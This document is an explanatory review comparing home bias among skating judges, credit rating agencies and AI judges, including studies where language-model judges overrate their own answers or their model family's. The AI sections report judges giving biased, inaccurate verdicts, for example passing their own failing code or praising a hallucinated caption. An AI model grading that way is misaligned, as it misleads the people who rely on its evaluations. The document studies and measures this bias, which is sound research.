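Vote trading is hard to find by comparing judges within a panel, because the other judges are no longer a neutral baseline. Suppose eight judges score a skater, and the one from the skater's country adds three points. The table shows what happens under three possible reactions by the other seven, if the panel's score is a plain average.

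| Reaction of the other seven judges | Compatriot's score minus the others' average | Gain that this difference suggests | Skater's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Each adds 1 point | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each takes off 3/7 of a point | 3.4 | 0.43 | 0 |

In the second row, the skater gains the most and the compatriot judge looks the least biased. An analyst who sees only this panel would underestimate the advantage by a factor of five.

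To get round this, Zitzewitz compares the same skater's scores from panels with and without a compatriot:

score = b × (1 if a compatriot is on the panel) + skater's usual level + generosity of the round + error

Here b is the total advantage from all the judges. In the seasons before the 2002 scandal, only 25–30% of it came from the compatriot judge, and the rest came from the other judges. The second row of the table has nearly the same split, with three of the ten extra points coming from the compatriot and seven from the rest of the panel.

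Unlike the comparison within a panel, this one has the weakness of comparing different performances. Skaters might perform better at events where a compatriot is judging, for instance because good performances and compatriot judges are both more common close to home. Zitzewitz checks this in several ways. Allowing for the event's location reduced the estimates by only about 10%. Parts of the score that leave judges little or no discretion, such as the fixed points for difficulty and the deductions for falls, didn't rise when a compatriot was judging. Skaters also gained nothing from judges who shared their initials, a placebo test that a faulty method might have failed. In 15,159 performances from 2003 to 2009, a compatriot on the panel added about 0.6 points to a skater's total, which averaged 59.

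The extra credit from other judges also follows a pattern that looks like vote trading. A compatriot judging a different discipline at the same event, such as ice dance for a pairs skater, raised the skater's marks by 0.09 points, compared with 0.39 for a compatriot on the skater's own panel. Zitzewitz's earlier study tried every division of the ten main skating countries into two blocs. The best fit put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other, with China and Japan in neither. This closely matched the alleged voting in the 2002 pairs event, which Zitzewitz had left out of the data. Shared taste could lead a French judge to favor Russian skaters, but it wouldn't make that preference stronger when a Russian is also on the panel.

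The only evidence for the deals is patterns in scores, because nobody recorded the deals themselves. The method also can't show which scores were right, since a judge from the athlete's own country might only be offsetting an unfair disadvantage.

In ski jumping, Zitzewitz found that a jumper with a compatriot on the panel got a higher score from that judge but very slightly lower scores from the other four, and ended up no better off (third row of the table). Using later data, Krumer and colleagues confirmed the compatriot's bias but found no significant change in the other judges' scores (first row). The compensation Zitzewitz found was small, so it may have faded since or been partly chance. Neither study found trading. Comparisons within a panel should therefore give roughly the right estimate of bias for ski jumping, while those for skating, including the ones from 2018 and 2026, may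 well underestimate it.

### Home bias in sovereign credit ratings

A national AI institute is more like a credit rating agency than a lone skating judge. The institute has a staff and a written method, publishes its verdict under one name, and depends on its own country's government. Credit rating agencies issue sovereign ratings, which estimate how likely a government is to repay its debts, usually on a scale that starts at AAA. In 2013, the American agency Moody's gave the United States AAA, while the Chinese agency Dagong gave it an A, five steps lower.

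*The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017) studies nine agencies that rated up to 143 countries and territories between 1990 and 2013. Three of the agencies are from the United States, two are from Japan, and one each is from Canada, China, Cyprus and Germany. The study converts their letter ratings to a 21-point scale and predicts each rating from the country's circumstances, such as income, growth, inflation, debt, past defaults and the rule of law. These factors alone explain 86% of the variation in ratings. The study then tests whether agencies rate their home countries higher than predicted.

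Credit rating agencies rate their home countries higher by 0.95 points on average, or almost one full step. From September 2008, when the financial crisis became acute, the difference was 1.7 points. One step can matter because some investors are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain rating.

The prediction may leave out something that affects a country's credit risk. The United States, for example, prints the world's main reserve currency, which makes its debt safer than its other figures suggest. Fuchs and Gehring therefore also compared different agencies' ratings of the same country at the same time. The dollar's status is the same for Moody's and Dagong, so it cancels out when their ratings are compared, just as the quality of a performance cancels out when nine judges' scores for it are compared. The home bias remained statistically significant in this stricter test.

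The rating scale's upper limit hides some home bias. The German agency Feri gave Germany AAA throughout, but the statistical model predicted a score above 21 points, the top of the scale, so Feri could not have rated Germany higher than predicted. Using a method that accounts for this limit, Fuchs and Gehring found significant home bias at Feri and four other agencies. Eight of the nine agencies showed it under at least one of the two methods, this one or a simpler one.

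The evidence is against the most innocent explanation for the bias, that agencies have better information about their own country. If home agencies knew more, they should be the first to change a rating when conditions change, but they seem to be slower than foreign agencies. Having an office in a foreign country also made no significant difference to the rating an agency gave that country.

Language explains much more. The more a country's languages differ from those of the agency's home country, the lower its rating. After 2008, if two countries had the same economic and political figures, one as linguistically distant from the United States as China could expect a rating about half a point lower than one as close as the Netherlands. When Fuchs and Gehring controlled for language, the home country's separate advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They think linguistic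 similarity is a proxy for cultural closeness, which makes people trust a country more and see its risks more optimistically.

The study could test the part about trust on only one agency, Feri, because the survey of how much Germans trust other nations covers a limited set of European countries. For Feri, the effect of language disappeared after the analysis accounted for trust. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for a claim about nine agencies. The study also acknowledges that analysts may have private information that no outsider can measure.

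Political and commercial pressure may play some part. Agencies gave better ratings to countries where banks from the agency's home country had lent heavily, though the effect was small. The evidence that they favoured their home government's allies was weak at best. Governments have ways to punish an agency. Two weeks after the small American agency Egan-Jones downgraded the United States in 2012, the US securities regulator brought a case against it over alleged misstatements in a 2008 application, though the timing may have been a coincidence. Standard & Poor's, which had also downgraded the country, called a $5 billion government lawsuit against it retaliation for the downgrade.

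The agencies also gave government debt and current account deficits less weight at home than abroad. This is especially relevant to institutes that publish their methods, because an agency's written method can list the same factors for every country while its analysts and the committee that sets the final rating judge those factors differently.

### Implications for AI evaluation

AI evaluators could copy the skating design more easily than any sports federation could. A skater performs once, for that day's panel, but anyone can save a model's answers and send the same text to graders in ten countries. A small, steady preference can't be seen in a single answer, so the check would have to combine many, though a few dozen might be enough if the graders were as biased as skating judges. The tasks also shouldn't be too easy, because favouritism can't be detected when every grader gives the home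 model full marks, as Feri did for Germany.

Nobody can convert 0.45 standard deviations in skating, or one step in a credit rating, into months of lag between Chinese and American models. Comparing proportions is safer. In Zitzewitz's data, one judge's bias was about an eighth of the usual spread between skaters in a round. A bias of that relative size probably wouldn't make a weak model look like a leading one, but it could reorder models that are close together, like the top ten on Arena.

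The evidence from sport also covers only grading, one of the five choices an AI evaluator makes. A skating judge grades a programme the skater has chosen, under rules others have written. Rating agencies, like AI institutes, also decide what to count and how to weight it. Neither their written methods nor their concern for their reputation removed their home bias.

One could apply Fuchs and Gehring's method to AI institutes by predicting each model's published score from its results on tests with answer keys, then checking whether home models score higher than predicted. This would be difficult because few institutes publish scores for enough models from enough countries. Also, rating agencies all claim to measure the same thing, the risk that a government won't pay its debts, whereas a Chinese and an American institute may have good reasons to measure different abilities.

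Explicit vote trading seems less likely in AI evaluation, since most evaluators publish separately and have no votes to trade. But evaluators from allied countries may favor the same models, which would hide their bias when panel members are compared with each other, as vote trading did in skating.

Career pressure could affect people at a government institute much as it affects skating judges, because the government whose models they test also controls their budget and appointments. An AI judge doesn't depend on a federation for future appointments, so it faces no such pressure. Familiarity is the only mechanism from sport that could plausibly apply to it, and the text most familiar to a language model is the kind it writes itself.

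## AI judges that favour their own model family

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency applied to answers from other models in its series or by its developer. Family preference is more like a skating judge giving extra points to skaters from their own country.

Researchers suspected both soon after they began to use language models as judges. According to Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues compared how often AI judges and humans picked each model's answers in 2023, and took it as a sign of bias when a judge favoured its own answers more than humans did. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) then linked self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by people or other models. The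 models in these studies are now several generations old, and the methods left an obvious objection unanswered.

### A judge may be right to prefer its own answers

A strong model may rate itself highly because its answers are good. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall, so its high self-ranking was largely deserved. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of the competing ones, but it still overrated itself, because the other judges ranked its answers even lower.

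*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) points out that earlier studies mostly used open-ended tasks such as conversation and summarising, where it is hard to tell which answer is better. Researchers have since tried to separate bias from quality using outside judgements, regression, and panels of models judging the same answers.

### An outside judgement of quality

Chen and colleagues call the verdict of their three-model panel (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) the gold judgement. Suppose a model judges its own answers against a rival's. If δ is the true difference in quality and b is the judge's bias towards itself, the DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

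DBG = σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

averaged over all the questions. As in item response theory, σ turns a difference into a probability. For two equally good answers, a bias of b = 0.5 raises the judge's chance of picking its own from 50% to 62%, so the DBG score is 12 points. For a model whose answers already deserve to win 95% of the time, the same bias adds only about 2 points.

The judges in this study were mainly Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, open-weight models from 2024. In one series, Qwen models of different sizes judged their own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B (70B means 70 billion weights). The DBG score was 41.7 points for the 0.5B model and 2.1 for the 14B model. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, whereas earlier studies typically found more self-preference in larger models.

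Both patterns could come from the way the bias was measured. Earlier studies often counted a strong model's deserved wins as bias. The DBG score can count random choice as bias. A judge choosing at random would give itself half the wins, so if the gold judgement gave a tiny model only 8%, that model would score 42 points, about what the smallest Qwen got. Roytburg and colleagues found much the same problem with judges that grade questions they got wrong themselves.

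The DBG score is more informative for competent judges, whose scores tend to be small. Three 32B models scored 0.6, 2.6 and 4.8 points. QwQ-32B scored lowest, but its answers won 92.4% of the time by the gold judgement, which left little room for a higher score. Converted to b, its bias is about 0.09, close to the 0.11 of the model that scored 2.6.

### A regression that controls for quality

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use a regression, with human scores as the reference, to estimate how much a judge raises its scores for its own answers and for those of its model family. In November 2024, nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral answered 596 requests and judged all 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as completeness and correctness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the strongest of the nine models.

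As judges, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, but two older Claude models barely did. Llama 3 8B underrated its own, especially for faithfulness to the text an answer is based on. The Claude and GPT judges also overrated other models in their families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The bonuses were small, around 0.02, and most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the same size as the bonuses.

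The human scores are a noisy reference, because the raters' agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The regression also assumes that the judge and the humans otherwise have the same preferences. If a judge favours long answers more than people do, and also writes long ones, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length, the estimates hardly changed. They also got similar results when they replaced the human scores with those of AI judges from other families.

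### Four families judging one another

Awuni and colleagues use a crossed panel that needs no outside reference. Its four model families, all from 2024, are Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. No judge grades its own text, so the experiment measures family preference separately from self-preference.

The four candidates form six pairs. For each of 194 requests, all four judges compared every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. That makes 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgements. The table gives the share of points each candidate won.

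| Candidate's family | From the judge of its own family | From the other three judges | Lift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (before rounding) |

Every family did better with its own judge than with the others, by 6.7 points on average. The row-wise comparison, which mixes bias with answer quality, made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased. Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel, which raised its row-wise figure by 8.4 points, and Yi's were the weakest, which lowered its figure by 8.0.

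Each judge might favour answers from its own family because they have real merits that the other judges miss. To check, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The team excluded one annotator under rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. In the pairs the team could match with the judges' verdicts, the family coefficient was 0.370, meaning that sharing a family with the judge multiplied a candidate's odds of winning by about 1.4. Adding the human verdict changed the coefficient to 0.382. So the quality that humans could see doesn't explain the advantage, though annotators who agree on only two-thirds of the pairs could easily miss small differences.

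The judges were also inconsistent, changing the winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p regardless of order, it reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. Some judges must therefore have been choosing by position. Gemma was the worst, reversing itself in 78.8% of cases.

Awuni and colleagues count a pair as a draw if the judge's verdict reverses when the answers swap positions. This cancels the effect of position, but it also hides any family preference in that pair. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. This figure isn't a corrected estimate, because more consistent judges such as Qwen contribute many more of those pairs than Gemma does. The lift was positive in all 72 variants of the main analysis but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction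 is much better established than its size.

### Newer judges

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues has a similar design and uses judges from 2026. It compares the rank a model gives each of its own answers with the average rank that answer gets from the other seven judges. The ranks below follow from the published win rates and rank differences, and 1 is the best.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Difference |
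|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. GPT-5.6 Sol would come first or second if it were the only judge, but it came fourth across all eight. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers at about 2, so Opus could hardly have ranked them more than one position higher. The German rating agency Feri had the same problem when rating Germany, because it couldn't go above AAA.

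Scores and ranks gave different results. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This can happen when a strict judge gives its own answers low scores and other models' answers even lower ones. Ranks avoid this problem because every judge assigns the same eight places.

Ansari and colleagues also report a family figure of 1.27 positions, but it includes each judge's verdict on its own answers, so it isn't separate evidence of family preference. In a second experiment, the same models played the physician in 200 simulated consultations, and self-preference was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. Physicians have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so each judge's verdicts can only be compared with those of the other AI judges. This leaves open the possibility that GPT-5.6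 Sol judges its own answers more accurately than the other judges do.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 AI judges from 2025 to decide whether answers met requirements that a program can also check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. They then counted how often each judge passed an answer that had failed the program's check. On the programming tests, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 20 times as often as code from unrelated models.

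That ratio overstates the problem, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly and very rarely misjudged other models' code. GPT-5 also probably fails mainly the hardest tests, which are hard to judge too, but Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty. On the simpler requirements, such as the one about commas, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias towards themselves.

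On HealthBench, a medical test whose criteria are partly subjective, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges. Meta's two Llama 4 models were less lenient with their own answers than with other models', although they favoured themselves on the programming tests.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five judges with human voters on 4,000 pairs of answers from Arena. The votes and the models that wrote the answers date from 2025, while four of the judges are from 2026. They measured how much more each judge favoured its own company's models than the voters did, then subtracted the same figure for other companies' models. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured its own company's models by 19 points, Claude Opus 5.5 by 17 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 13. OpenAI's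 GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference, and Claude Haiku 4.5 disfavoured Anthropic's models by 14 points.

The figure for Opus 5.5 depends heavily on using voters as the standard, and their taste is not neutral. Opus favoured Anthropic's models by 10.1 points more than the voters did. Relative to the voters, GPT-6 Luna favoured the same models by 24.5 points and Gemini Flash-Lite disfavoured them by 11.0, which averages to 6.8 points in their favour. Opus therefore favoured Anthropic by only about 3 points more than those two outside judges did on average. Much of its 17-point own-family preference comes from low marks for the Mistral and Alibaba models, which all five judges rated lower than the voters did. Gemini Flash-Lite still has an own-family preference of about 11 points when the other four judges are the standard.

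Several smaller checks found little or no own-family bias. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), judges from the Llama, Qwen and Sarvam families gave answers from their own family scores that differed from outside judges' scores by less than 0.04 standard deviations. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of leniency towards a judge's own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same kind of comparison as Awuni and colleagues and found a lift of 3.8 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama, but −2.8 for Qwen.

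*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives enough figures to apply the two-country arithmetic to two AI judges. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged AI agents built on each other's models. On task accuracy, their biases add up to 11 points in favour of their own sides. On the quality of the agents' descriptions, they add up to −3, a net bias against their own sides.

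The form of the question may be one reason for the mixed results. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when a judge chose between two answers than when it rated a single answer or checked it against a list. But the story study also used win rates, and its Qwen judge was harder on its own family. A bias measured for Qwen or Claude on one task may therefore not hold for the next version or a different task.

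### Text that is easy to predict

The leading explanation for self-preference is that judges favour familiar text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or part of a word), so its text consists mostly of tokens to which it assigns a high probability. A model with similar training can probably predict that text easily too. If a judge tends to give higher marks to predictable text, it will favour its own output and that of related models, even without information about which model wrote each text.

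Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each judge found the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 (a probability of about 50%) for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 (about 25%) for the others.

They then added this predictability to their statistical model, and the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Belonging to the judge's family had raised a candidate's odds of winning by about 35%. With predictability held constant, it raised them by about 12%, which was still statistically significant.

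This association doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. A common cause, such as a shared way of organising answers, could lead the judge both to predict a related model's text more easily and to prefer it. Easily predicted text may also be better in ways that the judge should reward. And in this kind of model, adding a variable can change the coefficients even if that variable isn't the cause, so 61% isn't the share of the bias that familiarity explains.

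A direct test would vary how predictable answers are without changing their quality. Chen and colleagues came fairly close when they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same style. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. This suggests that style matters, although rewriting changes many features of a text at once and the researchers did not measure predictability.

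Self-recognition may be part of the same mechanism. Like Panickssery and colleagues, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is related to a judge's ability to identify its own text. One clue a model could use is that its own text is highly predictable to it.

### Similar models and shared training data

Awuni and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues (2025) showing that AI judges favour models that behave like them, even if another developer made them. In Awuni and colleagues' own panel, however, similarity of style and meaning did not predict which answers a judge preferred. Their measure of similarity was broad and would miss habits such as using lists.

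Developers can also make two models similar by training one on the other's answers. If the model that supplied the answers later acts as the judge, it may overrate the model trained on them, a problem that researchers call preference leakage. The two models can come from different companies and so look independent.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that read images, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several older ones. Each model wrote captions for 4,500 pictures and scored the captions from all 12. After adjustment for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's captions, all 12 favoured their own captions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about beehives and a beekeeper, although the picture showed only wood.

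One of the judges, LLaVA-1.5, also favoured two of its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, by 1.4 and 1.3 standard deviations. LLaVA-NeXT reused training data from LLaVA-1.5, as well as the component that links the older model's image and language parts. LLaVA-OneVision was trained on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. This pattern fits preference leakage, but the models share so much else that the cause could just as well be common ancestry.

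Chen and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same collection of conversations and had each judge its own answers against the other's. The DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions Meta and Alibaba released. Training two models on the same data seems to reduce each one's bias towards its own answers over the other's.

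Sorting judges by country of origin may not show which models they favour. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and China's DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other's captions, but couldn't determine why because the training data are not public. If a Chinese developer trained a model on an American model's answers, the American model might overrate the Chinese one when judging it, and a check for bias towards models from the judge's own country would miss this.

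### Close rankings and the make-up of the panel

A lift of 6.7 points is large compared with the gaps at the top of many rankings. Awuni and colleagues compared it with the gaps between adjacent models in the May 2026 top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a ranking that uses an AI judge. Eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7 points, and the median was 1.09. The lift and the gaps don't quite measure the same thing, so the comparison shows only the rough scale of the effect.

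The same lift would raise a model's win rate against an equal rival from 50% to 56.7%. This equals about 47 points on Arena's rating scale, where only 26 points separated first place from tenth in November 2026. Arena's voters are people, so AI judges did not cause those gaps, but an AI judge with this bias could easily reorder models that close. If it were one of four equally weighted judges, it would raise the model's average win rate by about 1.7 percentage points, still more than the median gap on AlpacaEval.

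Awuni and colleagues also tested how changing the panel affects individual verdicts. They started from a balanced panel with one judge from each family. Using a panel in which a judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes. Favouritism doesn't account for all of these changes, because any change of judges will tip some close decisions. Removing one family from a balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. A panel with only Gemma judges differed from the balanced one in 58.3% of outcomes, mostly because Gemma so often chose the answer presented first.

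In Han and Kim's data, human votes put Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine models, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both put it fourth. Medical evaluators have a particular reason to check for such shifts. They use OpenAI's models as judges more than any others, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite, and the two OpenAI judges in the medical study had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges.

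## Whether an AI judge's country of origin matters

AI judges tend to favour models from their own family, but companies in the same country often build separate families. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, for example, come from rival Chinese companies. If Chinese judges generally overrate answers from other Chinese companies' models, the preference is national. No published study seems to have tested this for general ability. The nearest evidence comes from American and Chinese models that judged political answers or pictures, and any national effect there is small.

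### Reasons to expect a national preference, and reasons to doubt it

If an AI judge doesn't know which model wrote an answer, it can favor models from its own country only by favoring how they write. For a Chinese judge to do this, Chinese models would have to write more like each other than like American models.

Shared training text could lead an AI judge to favour models from its own country, because judges tend to favour text that they find easy to predict. Hiring local people to rate a model's answers during training could have the same effect. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, would make two Chinese models more alike if one were distilled from the other. Distilling an American model would instead make a Chinese model more like the American one.

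Regulation is another possible cause. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so models from different Chinese companies probably treat sensitive subjects in similar ways. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked five Chinese models, five American ones and one French one about disputes between China and the US. On a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American models +0.12. The difference was 1.50 points on Taiwan but only 0.14 on the dominance of the dollar. A judge with such leanings might mark down a foreign model's answer about Taiwan, but it would have no obvious reason to mark down that model's answer to a geometry problem.

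An effect of the test's language can be mistaken for an effect of the judge's origin. When Guey and colleagues asked in Mandarin, all 11 models became more pro-China. The average shift was 0.84 points, about as large as the difference between Chinese and American models. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) also found that models tend to score a country higher when asked in its language. A Chinese evaluator who instructs an American judge in Chinese might therefore get different verdicts on questions about countries than in English.

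On ordinary tasks, changing the language seems to make judges less consistent without favouring either side. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four judges 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture. Switching from English reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts. When the two answers were translations of each other, the judges mostly called a tie, and their other verdicts favoured Chinese more often than English. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that the ranking of judges by accuracy stayed much the same across 15 languages, which is evidence against the idea that each judge works best in its maker's language.

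Developers everywhere train on much of the same public text, which is the main reason to doubt that models have a national preference. This would explain why American models, too, become more pro-China in Mandarin. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) compared four models' answers about the permanent members of the UN Security Council with reference points drawn largely from voting records. All four models, Alibaba's Qwen3, two American models and a French one, leaned against China and towards the United States. In the Guey study, however, a later Qwen model leaned clearly towards China. A model's bias for or against its own country seems to depend on the version and the question, so it is a poor guide to how the model will mark work by other companies from that country.

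### How American and Chinese judges compare

Guey and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to judge which position models took in 1,505 answers where they had written free text instead of choosing an option. They then repeated the judging with a Chinese-developed model. The two judges gave identical scores to 97.9% of the answers, disagreeing on about 32. GPT-4o mini was the most pro-American of the 11 models when it answered the questions itself, so its leaning evidently had little effect on how it judged other models' answers.

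Identifying which side a text takes is much easier than judging which of two good essays is better. An AI judge could identify sides perfectly and still prefer essays by models from its own country.

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, chose a task that leaves far more room for taste. Three American judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three Chinese ones (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL Flash) looked at 626 pictures of food, clothing and buildings, half of them American in style and half Chinese. They answered a question about each picture on a scale from 1 to 5. Five American and five Chinese annotators did the same, and the two groups' ratings differed by an average of 1.77 points. The study then calculated each judge's tilt:

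tilt = (average distance from the American ratings) − (average distance from the Chinese ratings)

A positive tilt means the judge's scores are closer to those of the Chinese annotators. The average tilt was +0.34, and judges from both countries leaned this way on the Chinese pictures. AI judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and when the two groups of annotators disagreed, the Chinese annotators usually gave the higher score.

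American origin lowered an AI judge's tilt by 0.096 points. This is the expected direction, but instructing a judge to answer as an American or a Chinese person had an effect about five times as large. When Lee and colleagues measured closeness by correlation instead of distance, they found no significant effect of origin (p = 0.52).

The result for distance is highly statistically significant, but mostly because there were so many pictures. There were only six judges, who can be split into two groups of three in ten ways. Even if the national grouping produced the largest difference of the ten, that would happen by chance one time in ten. The study shows whose taste a judge shares, but because a single Google model made all the pictures, it doesn't show whether a judge favours its own country's AI models.

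*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) compares an American judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with a Chinese one, Z.ai's GLM-4.7. Both scored the same answers from three American models, three Chinese models and one French model. None of the seven came from either judge's developer, so self-preference and family preference can't explain the results. Each model analysed pairs of invented military incidents, identical except that the two countries swapped roles. The judges scored how unequally the model treated the countries, from 0 (no difference) to 15.

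GLM scored every model's treatment as more unequal than Claude did, by 1.52 to 2.17 points, but the two judges ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93). The narrow range of these gaps limits the possible national bias, because the average gap can be at most 0.65 points larger for the American models than for the Chinese ones (2.17 − 1.52). For comparison, the best and worst models were about 2.1 points apart in Claude's scores.

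The published figures allow a further calculation that Abboud and colleagues did not make. For each model, they report the gap between its score on countries in conflict or tension and its score on fictional or friendly countries. A smaller gap is better, so a judge that favours models from its own country should give them smaller gaps than the other judge does.

| Model | Country | Gap according to Claude | Gap according to GLM | GLM minus Claude |
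|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | US | 0.49 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | US | 0.64 | 0.69 | +0.05 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | US | 0.78 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | France | 0.88 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 1.32 | 1.02 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | China | 1.73 | 1.59 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | China | 2.12 | 2.17 | +0.05 |

The last column averages −0.02 for the American models and −0.13 for the Chinese ones, so the two judges' biases towards their own countries' models add up to about 0.11 points. Without MiniMax, the sum falls to 0.02. The French model moved more than the Chinese average, although neither judge is French. Each gap has a margin of error of 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the data are equally consistent with no national preference.

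If GLM overrated Chinese models equally on both sets of countries, the subtraction would cancel that bias, so the calculation would not detect it. Only the looser limit of 0.65 points covers this case.

Abboud and colleagues also checked whether the judges reacted to the countries in the incidents, by replacing the countries' names with "Country X" and "Country Y". With Claude as judge, this lowered the scores for countries in conflict or tension by only 0.20 points more than the scores for fictional countries. With GLM, the difference was 0.13. Individual countries were more affected. When Claude found that an answer favoured one side in an incident between the United States and another country, it named the United States as the favoured side 79% of the time with the names visible and 54% with them hidden. Claude may have been using relevant knowledge or its own view of the country. This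 test concerns the countries that the answers discuss, and hiding the maker of the answer is a separate experiment.

*LLMs on Trial* (2025), which had models decide court cases, found no significant link between a developer's country and how consistent or biased the model's decisions were. This is only indirect evidence, because the models did not judge other models.

### Why existing panels cannot settle the question

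As in the two-country example, one judge per country is too few to show whether country matters. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared how judges from OpenAI, Google and the Canadian company Cohere rated the even-handedness of political answers. Cohere's model rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did, while the American judges' ratings of their own answers were within half a point of the others' ratings. The American judges' decisions about which answers were refusals correlated at 0.73 with each other and negatively with Cohere's. A reader who knew only the judges' countries might mistake these results for a difference between Canada and the United States.

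Larger panels rarely have the right mix of countries. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six models rank one another's answers, including answers to two sets of Chinese-language questions. The researchers work in China, but all six models came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing study of whether an AI judge's country of origin matters. Twelve models scored one another's answers to 420 general questions, with the names hidden and the answers in random order. Nine of the models were American, two were Chinese (DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5) and one was French. Only two of the 132 pairings of a judge with another model have a Chinese judge scoring a Chinese model. The raw scores are public, but if DeepSeek and Kimi scored each other generously, nobody could tell whether Chinese models generally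 do this or only these two.

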